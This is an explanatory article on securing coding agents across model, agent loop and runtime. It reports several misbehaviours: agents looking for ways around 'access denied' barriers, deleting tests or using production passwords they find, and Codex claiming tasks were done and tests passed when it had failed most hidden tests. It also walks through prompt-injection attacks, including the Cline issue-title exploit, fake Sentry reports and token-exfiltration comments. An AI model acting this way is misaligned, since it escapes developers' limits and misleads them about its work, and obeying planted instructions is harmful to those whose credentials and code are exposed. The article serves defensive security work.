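# Defence in Depth for Coding Agents: Securing the Model, the Agent Loop and the Runtime

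## The three layers of a coding agent and the idea of defence in depth

A coding agent is a language model with surrounding software that lets it read and edit the files in a repository (the folder that holds a project's code and history) and run commands. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. A developer types a request such as "fix the failing test", and the agent looks for the cause, changes the code, runs the test again and reports back.

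These abilities also make the agent worth attacking. It reads text that strangers wrote, and it runs commands on a machine that may hold the developer's passwords, keys and unpublished code. Defence in depth, an old idea in computer security, means protecting a system with several layers of controls, so that an attacker who gets past one does not get everything. Applying it to a coding agent requires first identifying the layers.

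### Model family, agent loop and runtime

*Components of A Coding Agent*, which Sebastian Raschka published in his newsletter Ahead of AI in April 2026, describes how coding agents fit together. A diagram in the article has three layers: a model family, an agent loop and "runtime supports".

The model family is the language model, or set of models, that reads the context (all the text it is given at each step) and proposes the next step. The agent loop is the software that repeatedly builds the context, receives the model's proposed action, decides whether that action may run, and returns the result to the model. The runtime is the environment where allowed actions run and everything they can reach, including files, the shell, the network, stored credentials, other tools on the host machine, and any sandbox (an enforced boundary on what the agent's commands can touch).

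Everything except the model is usually called the "harness", meaning the agent loop and the runtime together. Raschka's diagram counts the model as part of the harness, although his text elsewhere uses the word for the software around the model. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven such systems, follows the usual definition: "An agent is a model plus a harness."

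A coding agent doesn't need much code. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes Ark, a small research agent that Valente built in 1,471 lines of Python, only 18 of which are the loop itself. An agent can also work with few protections. Mini-SWE-agent, the smallest system that Barbaste and colleagues studied, has the command shell as its single tool, and its only built-in safety controls are limits on cost and on the number of steps. Every coding agent has these layers, but someone has to decide to add a defence to each one.

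### One turn with no attacker present

Suppose a developer opens a repository and asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes how Codex handles such a request, and other agents follow the same broad pattern.

The harness first assembles the context. Codex sends the model standing instructions, a list of the tools it may call, a message explaining the sandbox and when to ask for permission, any project-specific instructions, and the current folder and shell. The developer's request comes last. The model needs the added context because, as Raschka points out, "fix the tests" is not a self-contained instruction. The model has to learn which command runs the tests, and a likely source is an instruction file, which is a file in the repository, such as AGENTS.md, that the harness loads as guidance for the agent.

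The model then outputs either a final answer or a request to use a tool, in this case a request to run the test suite. The request is only text describing a command, so nothing has happened on the developer's machine yet.

Next the harness decides whether to run it. Raschka lists typical checks: whether the tool exists, whether its arguments are valid, whether the user must approve, and whether the path is inside the project folder. Products differ in who approves actions. In the Manual mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, the developer approves edits, test runs and most other commands. In Auto mode, a separate model called an approval classifier reviews actions instead.

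The command passes, and the runtime executes it. The test runner starts as an ordinary process that reads files and may start other processes or try to open network connections. In Codex, the test runner and any processes it starts inherit the sandbox's limits, as OpenAI notes specifically for test runners.

Finally, the agent adds the output to the context. Bolin describes how Codex appends the tool call and its result to the previous prompt and sends it all again. The model keeps no memory between requests, so, as Valente explains, the agent must rebuild the relevant context each time. With the error message now in its context, the model requests the file that caused the error, proposes an edit and runs the test again. When the test passes, it writes a message to the developer instead of another tool call, and the turn ends. According to Bolin, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls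 in one turn, and the history carries over into the next.

By that stage, much of the context is text the developer never typed and probably never read, such as source files, logs and test output. If there is no attacker, the agent just uses this text to find out what is wrong with the code.

### Permission to run and power to reach

Two of the steps in that turn are easy to confuse, but security requires keeping them separate. The agent loop controls whether a proposed action may run, and the runtime controls what the action can reach while it runs.

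OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* draws the same distinction in different terms. The "sandbox mode" sets what Codex can technically do when it runs a command, and the "approval policy" sets when Codex must stop and ask. By default, sandboxed commands on a developer's machine have no network access and can write only within the project folder and temporary directories.

A rule in Claude Code shows why the difference matters. A developer can forbid a command that fetches web pages, but Anthropic warns that such a rule matches the command as written, so it can miss another program that opens the same connection. A limit on the network itself applies however the command is worded. A decision by a rule, model or person fails when it is wrong about what an action will do, whereas a boundary fails when it has a gap or can be bypassed.

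The layers interact. When a Codex command needs something outside the sandbox, the harness asks for approval, and granting it gives that command wider access. A bad decision in the agent loop can therefore undo a limit set by the runtime.

Authors draw the line between the agent loop and the runtime in different places, so "runtime" can mean different things in different documents. In Raschka's account, "the runtime" performs the checks that come before a tool runs. Barbaste and colleagues use "runtime" for the whole harness, which they divide into seven subsystems. One of these, "safety and permissions", contains both the approval decision and the isolation of commands. Their account of Codex lists four parts in that subsystem: fixed rules, hooks (outside programs that the harness calls at set moments and that can block an action), a reviewing model called Guardian, and a sandbox that the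 operating system enforces. In the division used above, the rules, the hooks and Guardian belong to the agent loop, and the sandbox belongs to the runtime.

Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* divides the system another way, into a model layer, a "safety system" of filters and logging, an "application layer" that holds permissions and workflows, and a "positioning layer" that covers how the product is presented to users. These schemes do not contradict one another, since they sort the same parts for different purposes. But vendors can mean quite different things by "we secured the runtime", so it is safer to ask what a control checks or blocks than to rely on the name of its layer.

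### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model cannot separate instructions from data the way a database can. A database can receive a query and its values through separate channels, so that it never treats a customer's name as a command, whatever the customer typed.

The harness at first keeps its inputs separate. In Codex, each message has a role, and Bolin gives the order of priority as system, developer, user, assistant. Tool results are a separate kind of item. But before the model runs, the server combines all of this into one prompt and converts it into a single sequence of tokens, the integers that represent pieces of text. The role indicates how much weight the content should have, and the model learned in training how to treat it, but no mechanism inside the model stops low-priority text from influencing the next step.

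The roles are also coarse. Bolin explains that project instructions enter the prompt in the role of "user", the same role as the developer's own request. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex builds these instructions by joining the AGENTS.md files from the top of the project down to the current folder. A file in the repository can therefore reach the model with the same formal standing as the developer.

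The agent would be less useful if text from files could not influence its actions, because it could not pick up the test command from a README or the cause of a bug from a log. A written rule in the context, like any other text there, can influence the model but cannot force it to comply. When Valente noticed that the model behind Ark sometimes patched files it had never read, he added a line to its instructions forbidding this. The line helps to the extent that the model follows it, whereas a check in the harness that rejected such patches would work regardless.

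### Indirect prompt injection

In another version of the example, the developer makes the same request, but a stranger has planted an instruction in the material the agent will read. It is an instruction to do something unrelated to the test, such as sending a credential to an outside address.

Anthropic defines prompt injection as an attempt to override or manipulate an AI assistant's instructions by inserting malicious text. In the indirect form, the attacker places an instruction in content the agent reads while working, such as an issue, a repository file or a tool's reply, instead of sending it to the agent directly. The model then follows the instruction, which breaks the assumption that text the agent reads during a task is only information about the task.

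Even if an attacker tricks the model, the model's output is only a proposed action. The harm depends on how the agent loop checks that action and on the privileges of the process that executes it.

### Borrowed power

That power is often far greater than the task needs. A program that a developer starts normally runs under the developer's account and can open any file and use any stored login that the account can. Security engineers call this ambient authority, the power a program has merely because it runs as the user. In Claude Code's Manual mode, for example, the file tools need approval to touch anything outside the project folder, but a shell command, once the developer approves it, can write anywhere the developer's account can, unless the developer has turned on the sandbox.

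The resulting problem is decades older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler on a shared computer that had permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and when one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the system did not limit that permission to recording statistics.

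A coding agent that follows a planted instruction is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. The attacker who planted the instruction cannot read the developer's credentials, but the agent can, and the operating system treats the agent as the developer's own process. The agent's case is worse than that of Hardy's compiler, which took a file name from a user through a defined input, because the agent can take an entire plan of action from any text in its context.

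Two principles from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) apply here. One is least privilege, which means that a program should run with only the powers its job requires. To fix a failing test, an agent usually needs to read and edit the project and run the tests, but it seldom needs the developer's login keys. Microsoft applies the principle to agents by starting with no permissions and granting each one explicitly, preferably only for the duration of a single task. It also recommends that an agent never share its user's identity, because nobody can narrow the agent's permissions without a way to tell the two apart.

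Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to a protected resource, whatever path it takes. This is hard with coding agents because they can reach the same resource by several paths. The University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code distinguishes the built-in file tools from the shell and the programs it starts. Both reach the same files, but different layers govern them, and a control on one path does not automatically cover the other.

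The sandbox in Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* covers commands run through Bash, a widely used command shell. The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits on every Bash command and any process it starts. Codex has a comparable gap for tools that a user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to outside tools and data. Its sandbox applies to its own shell tool, and according to Bolin, MCP tools must enforce their own limits.

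### What defence in depth is for

In computing, defence in depth means placing several security controls at different points in a system, so that if one fails or an attacker bypasses it, another still protects the system. Microsoft argues that no single layer is enough for agents, mainly because tuning can make a model's behaviour safer but cannot guarantee safety, as that behaviour is probabilistic. This argument rests on how the systems are designed rather than on measurements, but it is consistent with the fact that models receive instructions and data in one stream.

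The phrase covers two aims, and a control may serve one without the other.

One aim is to have several chances to stop an attack. For example, the model may ignore the planted instruction to send a credential away. If it proposes the command anyway, a rule, a classifier or the developer may block it, and if the command runs, the sandbox may block the connection. Each defence lowers the chance that the attack succeeds, but only to the extent that it stops attacks the others miss, so a second classifier that makes the same mistakes as the first adds very little.

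The other aim is to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI makes secrets available while the environment is being set up and removes them before the agent starts work. An attacker can still fool the model just as easily, but can't make it send those secrets because it no longer has access to them.

Anthropic describes Claude Code's sandbox as serving this second aim, containing a prompt injection that has already worked, and claims that even a successful injection "is fully isolated". That claim is too strong for an agent whose job is to change code. A sandbox can keep the agent's commands away from login keys and outside servers, but it has to let the agent edit the project's own files, or the agent could not fix the test. A planted instruction can therefore lead the agent to make a harmful change to those files without crossing the sandbox's boundary,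 and the change leaves the sandbox when the developer accepts the patch.

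## Working out who can attack the agent and through what

A threat model is a written account of what an attacker might want from a system, which parts of it the attacker can influence, and what damage could follow. It should be written before choosing controls for a coding agent, because the same agent can be fairly safe on one project and easy to attack on another. In a private repository with five contributors, most of the text the agent reads comes from those contributors, while on a public project with an open issue tracker, anyone with an account can submit text for it to read.

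Drawing up the threat model takes four steps: listing what is worth protecting, listing everything the agent reads or loads, marking who can write to each of those inputs, and tracing each input to the layer it enters and the harm it can cause.

### The four steps

The list of things worth protecting is usually short and includes the source code, the credentials, the host machine and the build pipeline (the automated system that builds, tests and publishes the software). The list should also record what an attacker would do with each one, because the right defence depends on it. Limiting write access helps prevent an attacker from sabotaging source code, but it doesn't prevent one from copying a deployment token, a credential that lets its holder put new code into service.

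The list of what the agent reads or loads is longer, and it is easy to miss items. The harness loads some of them before the model starts, such as instruction files and tool descriptions. The model requests others as it works, such as source files, issues and web pages. Some may never appear in the context. For example, when the agent installs a package, the machine can run code that neither the model nor the developer has read.

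Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, argue that many serious harness failures are old operating-system and software problems, which agents speed up by chaining tools. Their examples include build hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set moments, and file paths that lead out of the project folder. If they are right, a list of attack routes needs to include the settings, links and scripts that affect what a command does, as well as text.

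The next step is to mark who can write to each item, which often includes people other than its owner. A company owns its server logs, but visitors can write to them if the server records what they type into a search box. The safest practice is to trust an item only as much as its least trusted writer, because the agent is a confused deputy that may act on that writer's text with the user's authority.

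The last step is to trace each item from the layer where it enters to the most valuable thing it could affect. An item that strangers can write to and that leads to a credential deserves attention first.

### Six attack surfaces

An attack surface is any resource, interface or stored state that an attacker can alter to change what the agent decides or does. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of the security controls built into coding agents, sorts these surfaces into six groups by the resource the attacker controls. The groups make a good checklist for the second step. The paper relates them to stages of the agent's working cycle, so their placement against the three layers below is inferred from its examples.

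| Attack surface | Who may be able to write to it | Model family | Agent loop | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository and workflow artifacts: code, comments, documentation, issues | Contributors; on a public issue tracker, anyone | Takes planted text for information about the task | Adds files and issues to the context | Runs planted code in tests and build scripts |
| Agent instructions and skills: instruction files, reusable skill packages | Maintainers, contributors whose changes they accept, skill authors | Takes planted text for project policy | Loads the files as guidance | Runs any scripts that come with a skill |
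| Tool interfaces: tool descriptions and replies | Tool suppliers, and anyone whose data a tool returns | Chooses tools and arguments on false grounds | Adds descriptions and replies to the context | Runs the tool, sometimes with the user's full authority |
| Knowledge and memory: saved notes, records, retrieved documents | Authors of the records; the agent itself in earlier sessions | Takes a false record for an established fact | Brings stored text back into later turns | Holds the stores that commands can alter |
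| External services and execution dependencies: packages, web services | Package publishers, service operators, users of a service | Follows instructions in a response | Adds responses to the context | Runs downloaded code |
| Direct user input | The user, and anyone else who can reach the input channel | Takes the text for the request itself | Passes it on as the user's message | Receives nothing directly, only the actions that follow |

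Some items belong in two rows. An issue, for example, is a workflow artifact, but the agent may fetch it from an outside service. Zhu and colleagues count an earlier benchmark of attacks through issues under both headings. Listing the item and who can write to it matters more than which row it goes in.

Most of the attacks that Zhu and colleagues built disguise an unauthorised action as a normal part of the job. In one task, maintenance documents present emptying a job queue as a necessary step in applying a repair. In another, a poisoned instruction file describes a privileged change to a registry as routine maintenance.

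The knowledge and memory row is easy to underrate. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the agent must reconcile case records that it gets through a database tool. The tool is genuine and unmodified, so vetting it would not help, but the attacker has altered the records, including those that establish which sources have authority. The false claims support one another, so an agent that checks the records against each other may still conclude that it should delete protected evidence.

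External dependencies can cause harm without misleading the model. In the benchmark's network tasks, the developer's request requires the agent to install packages or run a validation step, and the attacker has arranged for that step to send data out automatically. Because the agent is doing what the developer asked, a better model or a cleaner context would not prevent the leak, so the runtime has to block it.

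Zhu and colleagues left direct user input out of their tests to keep the user's instruction legitimate, but outsiders can sometimes reach that input too. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Cline package* describes a flaw in Kanban, a companion program to the coding agent Cline. Kanban ran a small server on the developer's machine, built on the assumption that only the developer would connect to it. The server did not check where connections came from, so any website the developer visited could insert prompts into the agent's input.

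### A stranger's comment and a deployment token

Suppose the failing test has an open issue on a public project, and the developer asks the agent to read the issue and fix the test. A stranger has commented that nobody can verify the fix until the project's deployment token is sent to an outside address. The token is on the machine the agent runs on, because the developer also deploys from it. In a very similar task from the benchmark, the release materials present posting a build token as a required step.

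In the threat model, the asset is the token, the item is the comment, and its writer is anyone with an account. The comment enters through the agent loop, and the harm is whatever the token permits. Along the way, each layer has at least one chance to stop it:

1. The agent loop fetches the issue and adds the comment to the context. It could leave out comments from people outside the project, or label them as untrusted so that later checks can take their origin into account.
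2. The model reads the comment. It could recognise that the request has nothing to do with the test and ignore it.
3. The model proposes an action that reads the token. The agent loop could refuse under a permission rule, a fixed rule that allows, denies or refers a named kind of action. The runtime could keep the token out of reach, so that there is nothing to read.
4. The model proposes sending the token away. A permission rule, an approval classifier or the developer could refuse.
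5. The command runs and tries to connect to the outside address. The runtime could block it through egress control, a limit on the network destinations that the agent's processes may reach.
6. The stranger receives the token. If whoever set up the runtime gave it a token that expires quickly or permits only one narrow operation, the stranger gains little.

In practice, there may be fewer than six chances. If the token is in an environment variable (a named value that programs inherit from the shell that starts them), one command can read and send it, so steps 3 and 4 become a single decision. If the outside address belongs to a service the project already uses, egress control may allow the connection.

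A harmful patch can bypass most of the list. The agent could fix the test and, in the same edit, add code that sends the token to an attacker the next time the build pipeline runs the tests, since the pipeline may hold its own copy. The controls that matter here are careful review of the patch and a pipeline that withholds deployment credentials from jobs that only run tests.

### Cline's issue titles

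The build pipeline was also the weak point in one of the best documented real cases. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up an agent on GitHub to sort incoming issues. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan, showed that the workflow inserted each issue's title directly into the agent's prompt. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent had shell access.

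Khan tested the flaw in a copy of the repository. An instruction in an issue title led the agent to install a package that Khan controlled, and the model had no chance to inspect the package's install script before it ran. According to Khan, this worked in every attempt.

The workflow itself could read the repository and write to issues but could not change the code, and the only secret directly exposed was the model's API key. But GitHub lets the workflows in a repository share a cache, which stores files to speed up later runs. Cline's nightly release workflow used files from that cache and also held the credentials for publishing Cline. An attacker who controlled the sorting agent could therefore plant files in the cache and wait for the release workflow to run them.

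The nightly credentials were as powerful as the main ones. Two of the three registries where Cline publishes its software tie a credential to the publisher, and the third ties it to a package that Cline used for both nightly and ordinary releases. An attacker who stole the nightly credentials could therefore publish an ordinary release to all of Cline's users.

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, got no answer despite several attempts, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within half an hour and began replacing its credentials. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) admits that the team deleted the wrong token for npm, a large public registry of JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used it to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program.

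That version stayed available for about eight hours, and the security firm StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The damage was slight because the version added only a step that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project, and did not affect Cline's editor extensions.

It is less certain than the rest how the intruder got the token. Rizwan traces the incident to the issue-sorting workflow. Khan calls that workflow the most obvious path but could not confirm it, and AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* describes the flaw as "reportedly exploited". Khan found signs that somebody had tampered with the release workflow's cache between 31 January and 3 February, before the flaw was public.

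The case shows why the fourth step has to cover more than the agent's own permissions. Whoever set up the workflow restricted its GitHub access sensibly, and anyone who assessed only that access would have rated the workflow low risk. Rizwan now describes giving an agent a shell in such a setting as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Cline has removed the sorting agent, stopped using the shared cache in workflows that hold publishing credentials, and replaced its permanent npm tokens. The team also now tests that a revoked credential no longer works, instead of relying on a management page that showed no active tokens.

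### Sentry's error reports

In the Cline case, it was clear that strangers wrote the issue titles. Outside input is harder to recognise with Sentry, a service that collects crash reports from running software, because its reports look like a company's own internal data.

A website sends its crash reports to Sentry using a key in the page's public code. Sentry designed the key to be public because it only lets the holder send reports, not read them. Anyone who finds the key can therefore send a false report. Developers can also connect a coding agent to Sentry through MCP so the agent can look up errors and fix them.

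Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack that exploits those two facts. Tenet's researchers sent false reports containing a "Resolution" section laid out like Sentry's own advice. When a developer asked an agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent treated the section as guidance and used the developer's full privileges to run a harmless package that the researchers controlled. Tenet calls the technique "agentjacking".

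The failed assumption was that replies from a trusted service contain only the service's own content. A threat model that listed Sentry as the writer of those reports would contain the same mistake, because anyone who can open the website can write them.

The figures all come from Tenet, an agent security firm, and should be read with some care. The firm found 2,388 organisations with usable keys exposed. Callahan (2026) explains in *Agentjacking* that the researchers counted them by passive reconnaissance. The number therefore measures how many organisations would accept a false report, not how many have developers whose agents read such reports and may run commands because of them.

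Tenet also reports that more than 100 agents acted on the planted errors. Hackread's *Agentjacking* changes this to agents at more than 100 organisations.

Press accounts also report a success rate of 85%. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* gives this figure for the most popular agents combined, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, while Callahan gives it for Claude Code alone. Neither gives the number of attempts, so the figure shows little more than that the attack often worked in Tenet's tests.

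According to Tenet, Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its root cause, calling it "technically not defensible". The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry instead added a filter for one specific piece of text, which blocks the demonstrated attack but little else. Sentry's position is understandable, because a service that accepts crash reports from any visitor's browser cannot easily tell a real crash from an invented one. The Next Web adds that support tickets, GitHub issues and documentation carry the same risk, so most of the defence has to be on the agent's side.

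Tenet stresses that firewalls and monitoring software miss the attack because every action in it is authorised. A threat model that covers only unauthorised access will also leave it out.

### Attackers, suppliers and the agent itself

In both cases, an outsider planted text and had no other access. A threat model should also cover harm from suppliers and from the agent itself, because different controls are useful against each.

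A malicious supplier writes something that the developer installs on purpose, such as a skill, a package or an MCP server (a program that connects an agent to an outside tool). The supplier doesn't need to trick the model, since the developer has already agreed to run the supplier's code. Checking the code at installation helps only for a while, because the code can change later. Hegelich and colleagues cite earlier research on this "rug pull", in which a harmless MCP server becomes malicious after people have installed it. MCP can't isolate such a server or limit its privileges, so whoever runs the server has to do both.

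An honest supplier can also become a source of harm. Users who installed Cline's unauthorised release received it through the usual channel, under the name of a publisher they already trusted. Khan had advised users to turn off automatic updates and stay on a known-good version. The threat model for an extension that can run code should therefore list the supplier as a writer, along with anyone who might steal the supplier's publishing credentials.

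Sometimes there is no attacker. An agent told to fix a failing test might delete the test, or find a production password on the machine and use it because the test needs a database. In either case, the model would be pursuing its goal in a way the developer would have forbidden if asked. In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached real outside systems. Zhu and colleagues cite both companies' reports as examples of how risks arise in practice.

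Hegelich and colleagues argue that when an agent breaks into a system, the decisive failure is the lack of least privilege or complete mediation in the harness or the target, not a failure of the model. This is a good reason to put hard limits outside the model, but it understates the model's role. No harness gets every limit right, and a model that keeps to its task tests those limits less often.

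Labelling text by origin doesn't prevent this kind of harm, because every instruction may have come from the developer. Limits on what the agent can reach still work, because they apply regardless of why it acted. The threat model therefore needs a separate entry for the agent itself, covering every file, credential and service it could reach even if none of the text it read were malicious.

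## Protecting the model: training, written rules and injection filters

When a coding agent reads a stranger's comment asking for the deployment token, the best outcome is that the model ignores the comment and keeps fixing the test, so the permission rules and sandbox have nothing to block. Developers try to make this more likely by training the model to resist such requests, writing security rules into its prompt, and filtering text before the model reads it.

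### How the model can fail

The most obvious failure is that the model follows the instructions in the comment. It can also do harm without detecting any instruction, because the attacker has presented the harmful step as part of the task. Zhu and colleagues planted maintenance documents of this kind in their benchmark. A model trained to ignore commands from untrusted sources may still rely on those sources' descriptions of how the project works.

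Anyone who can alter a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can also change its behaviour without touching the prompt. *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that even harmless fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, can weaken safety training. A company that fine-tunes an open model on its own code therefore can't assume that the original safety results still hold. It should check that the weights it downloaded match the publisher's, and repeat the injection tests after each round of training. A customer who uses a model over the internet can do neither and depends on the vendor's precautions. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encryption and tighter access controls for stored copies of Astra, the company's flagship model.

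The harness may also pass some of the work to a weaker model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8. Substitutions can also happen by accident. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) planned to test Codex CLI with a particular model but started it without naming one, so it ran its default. In 62 steps of the same study, Google's Gemini CLI recorded two different model names within a single step. Anyone relying on a model's test results should set a fixed model for each role in the harness, log which model answered, and judge the agent by the weakest model that reads untrusted text.

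A newer version of a model can be less resistant to prompt injection than the one before it. The personal blog cozypet reports that Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 when Anthropic tested both without extra safeguards.

### Training the model to rank instructions and resist attacks

Developers train models to prioritise instructions by message role and to give text from web pages or tools no authority to redirect the agent. OpenAI tests the first with direct attacks, in which a user tries to override system or developer instructions, and the second with indirect prompt injection.

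Adversarial training also trains the model against an attacker. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to search for text that diverts the model, and trains the model to resist such text while still completing legitimate tasks. Both goals are necessary because a model that ignored everything it read would resist every injection but could not use a log to find out why a test fails.

In OpenAI's internal tests of indirect injection, the share of queries in which the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, cutting the failure rate to about one-eighteenth of its earlier level. Astra resisted direct attacks 99.99% of the time. However, these tests come from the same GPT-Red programme that OpenAI uses for training, so they are better evidence about familiar kinds of attack than about new ones.

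A test with a simulated message board gives some further support, although it involved browsing rather than coding. OpenAI filled the board with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access, and repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour. The older GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples, while Astra followed them in none.

Astra did less well on a test, built by OpenAI after training had finished, of whether a model respects a barrier such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The stakes were low and OpenAI had turned off its other safeguards, but a model that does this in about one run in five still needs a firm limit outside the model itself.

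The main drawback of training is that only someone with access to the weights can do it, and Wu and colleagues point out that retraining is expensive. Most teams that use coding agents can only choose a model whose developer has trained it well.

Ranking also depends on how the harness labels text. In Codex, for example, the developer's request and AGENTS.md have the same role, so ranking can't help the model choose between the request and a line an attacker has put in the file. The model may still find the line suspicious, but better ranking won't solve this problem unless the agent loop also labels the file differently.

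### Security rules in the prompt

A team that can't retrain the model can still give it written rules about what to avoid. SkillShield, a defence by Wu and colleagues, puts a security policy in the system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request to the model. They generate the policy in advance, from either known attacks or records of an agent's past failures, and package it as a skill, a written document that extends what an agent can do. Agents usually open a skill only when the model selects it as relevant, but SkillShield loads the full text before the session starts, because a malicious first request could otherwise keep the model from opening it.

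The researchers tested SkillShield with six models on RedCode, a benchmark of harmful coding tasks. The attack success rate here is the share of harmful execution tasks that the agent carried out:

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 67.4% |
| One policy covering every class of attack | 43.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate filter model | 42.7% |
| A policy for a group of related classes | 36.2% |
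| A policy for the exact class of attack | 14.5% |

Every policy had the same maximum length, so a broader one had less room for detail about each threat. The 14.5% is a best case, since an operator seldom knows which kind of attack to expect. Part of the loss came from how the researchers merged the policies. They recovered 59% of the 29-point gap between the broadest and narrowest policies when they joined the single-class texts, within the same length limit, instead of generating one general text.

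The policy takes up space in every request, but it rarely made the models refuse ordinary work. They declined an average of 0.14% of 731 descriptions of legitimate software tasks on safety grounds. Wu and colleagues did not measure whether the agents could still complete those tasks.

The attack results are also limited because the harmful request came through the ordinary task channel, and the benchmark does not separately measure instructions hidden in an issue or a file. The researchers tried two kinds of disguise but did not tune either against the policy. Even so, the general policy lost its advantage over other defences at preventing harmful commands when a request asked the model to play a character.

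How much a written rule helps also depends on the model. In OpenAI's tests in workplace applications, a policy that told the model when to pause for approval cut Sol's rate of unintended harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0% with the same policy, and its data-leak rate was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

Many teams put their rules in a file in the repository instead. Dhuri tested this with a 278-word file and four agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. The agents worked in small repositories with no rules file, with his rules, or with a neutral file of the same length. Three of them also encountered temptations, including a planted instruction to send a token to an attacker-chosen address. Dhuri turned off the products' permission prompts to measure the effect of the file alone. In some runs, he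 placed a gate between the agent and a mock service to block and log forbidden requests. The gate was a simple filter with no model in it.

In 90 steps behind the gate, the agents attempted something forbidden five times, three times with no rules file and twice with one. All five attempts came from OpenCode, and the gate blocked every request. With only 15 runs per condition at each temptation, the difference between three and two is too small to be meaningful. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, the runs with no file and those with the rules file always had the gate in place for the three temptations that involved web requests. Only the runs with the neutral file had no gate, and in 7 of those 45 runs a forbidden request reached the service. The study therefore can't show how often the rules alone would have kept such a request from reaching the service.

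One result hints that written rules may sometimes have an effect. Without a rules file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the repository in all five runs. With the file, that token did not reach the service in any of the five runs, although the gate had to block one attempt to use a different token.

The file also lowered Codex CLI's pass rate on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other agents' rates changed by less than 2.5 points. Two of the rules conflicted on these tasks: one required the agent to add idempotency keys (labels that let a service recognise a repeated request), and the other required it to do exactly what the task specified. Codex followed the first. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, when it had failed more than half of the hidden tests. A team that adds a security rule should therefore retest the agent's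 ordinary work with tests that the agent didn't write.

Dhuri concludes that the file "acted as advice". That fits his results, but the study is too small to show how good the advice was.

### Filters on incoming text

An injection filter examines text before the main model reads it. It is often a smaller model that has learned to classify text, and it estimates how likely a passage is to contain an attack. If the estimate passes a threshold, the harness can remove the passage, attach a warning or stop and ask the developer. (An approval classifier, by contrast, judges the action that the model proposes.)

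A filter protects only the channels it is installed on. Wu and colleagues note that a filter on the user's request does not protect against instructions the agent finds later in the repository or in a tool's output. In the example, the developer's request is harmless, so the filter has to scan the issue and its comments. It should also scan the files and tool outputs that follow, and each check adds delay and cost.

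The filter must also target the right kind of content. Llama Guard 3, the filter in the SkillShield comparison, sorts text into 14 categories of harmful content. One covers abuse of code interpreters, but others cover topics such as defamation and elections. A polite comment saying that a release needs a token for verification may fit none of them.

False alarms also limit how useful a filter is. Suppose one in 10,000 passages contains an attack, and a filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless text. In 10,000 passages, it will raise about 100 false alarms and catch at most one attack. An agent that reads 200 passages in a session will get about two false alarms. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. The problem is worse in code, because repositories are full of legitimate instructions to run, install and delete things.

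A related technique marks where outside text came from instead of removing it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's version, called spotlighting, which isolates untrusted input. The harness puts markers around the outside text, and the prompt includes a rule against following instructions between them. The protection still depends on the model obeying that rule.

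### Attacks tuned to the defence

Once a defence is published, attackers can study it and adapt, but a test that uses a fixed list of old attacks doesn't account for this. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by a user to get round a model's safety training), using attacks tuned to each defence. The defences included methods based on training, prompting and filtering.

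The researchers used several general search methods. Gradient descent uses a model's internal calculations to find changes to the text that bring the attack closer to success. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for attempts that work. Random search tries many variations and keeps the best. Human attackers also contributed ideas. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the papers that introduced the defences had reported rates close to zero.

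Those percentages describe attackers who could keep searching, so they don't measure how often a single planted comment works. A stranger on an issue tracker may get only a few tries and may never see the model's response. The paper also predates the models in the latest system cards, so its figures don't apply to them directly. But it does undermine a common kind of evidence for new defences, that they stop every attack on an old list. SkillShield's results against fixed disguises are evidence of that kind, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that attacks tuned to their policy need a separate test.

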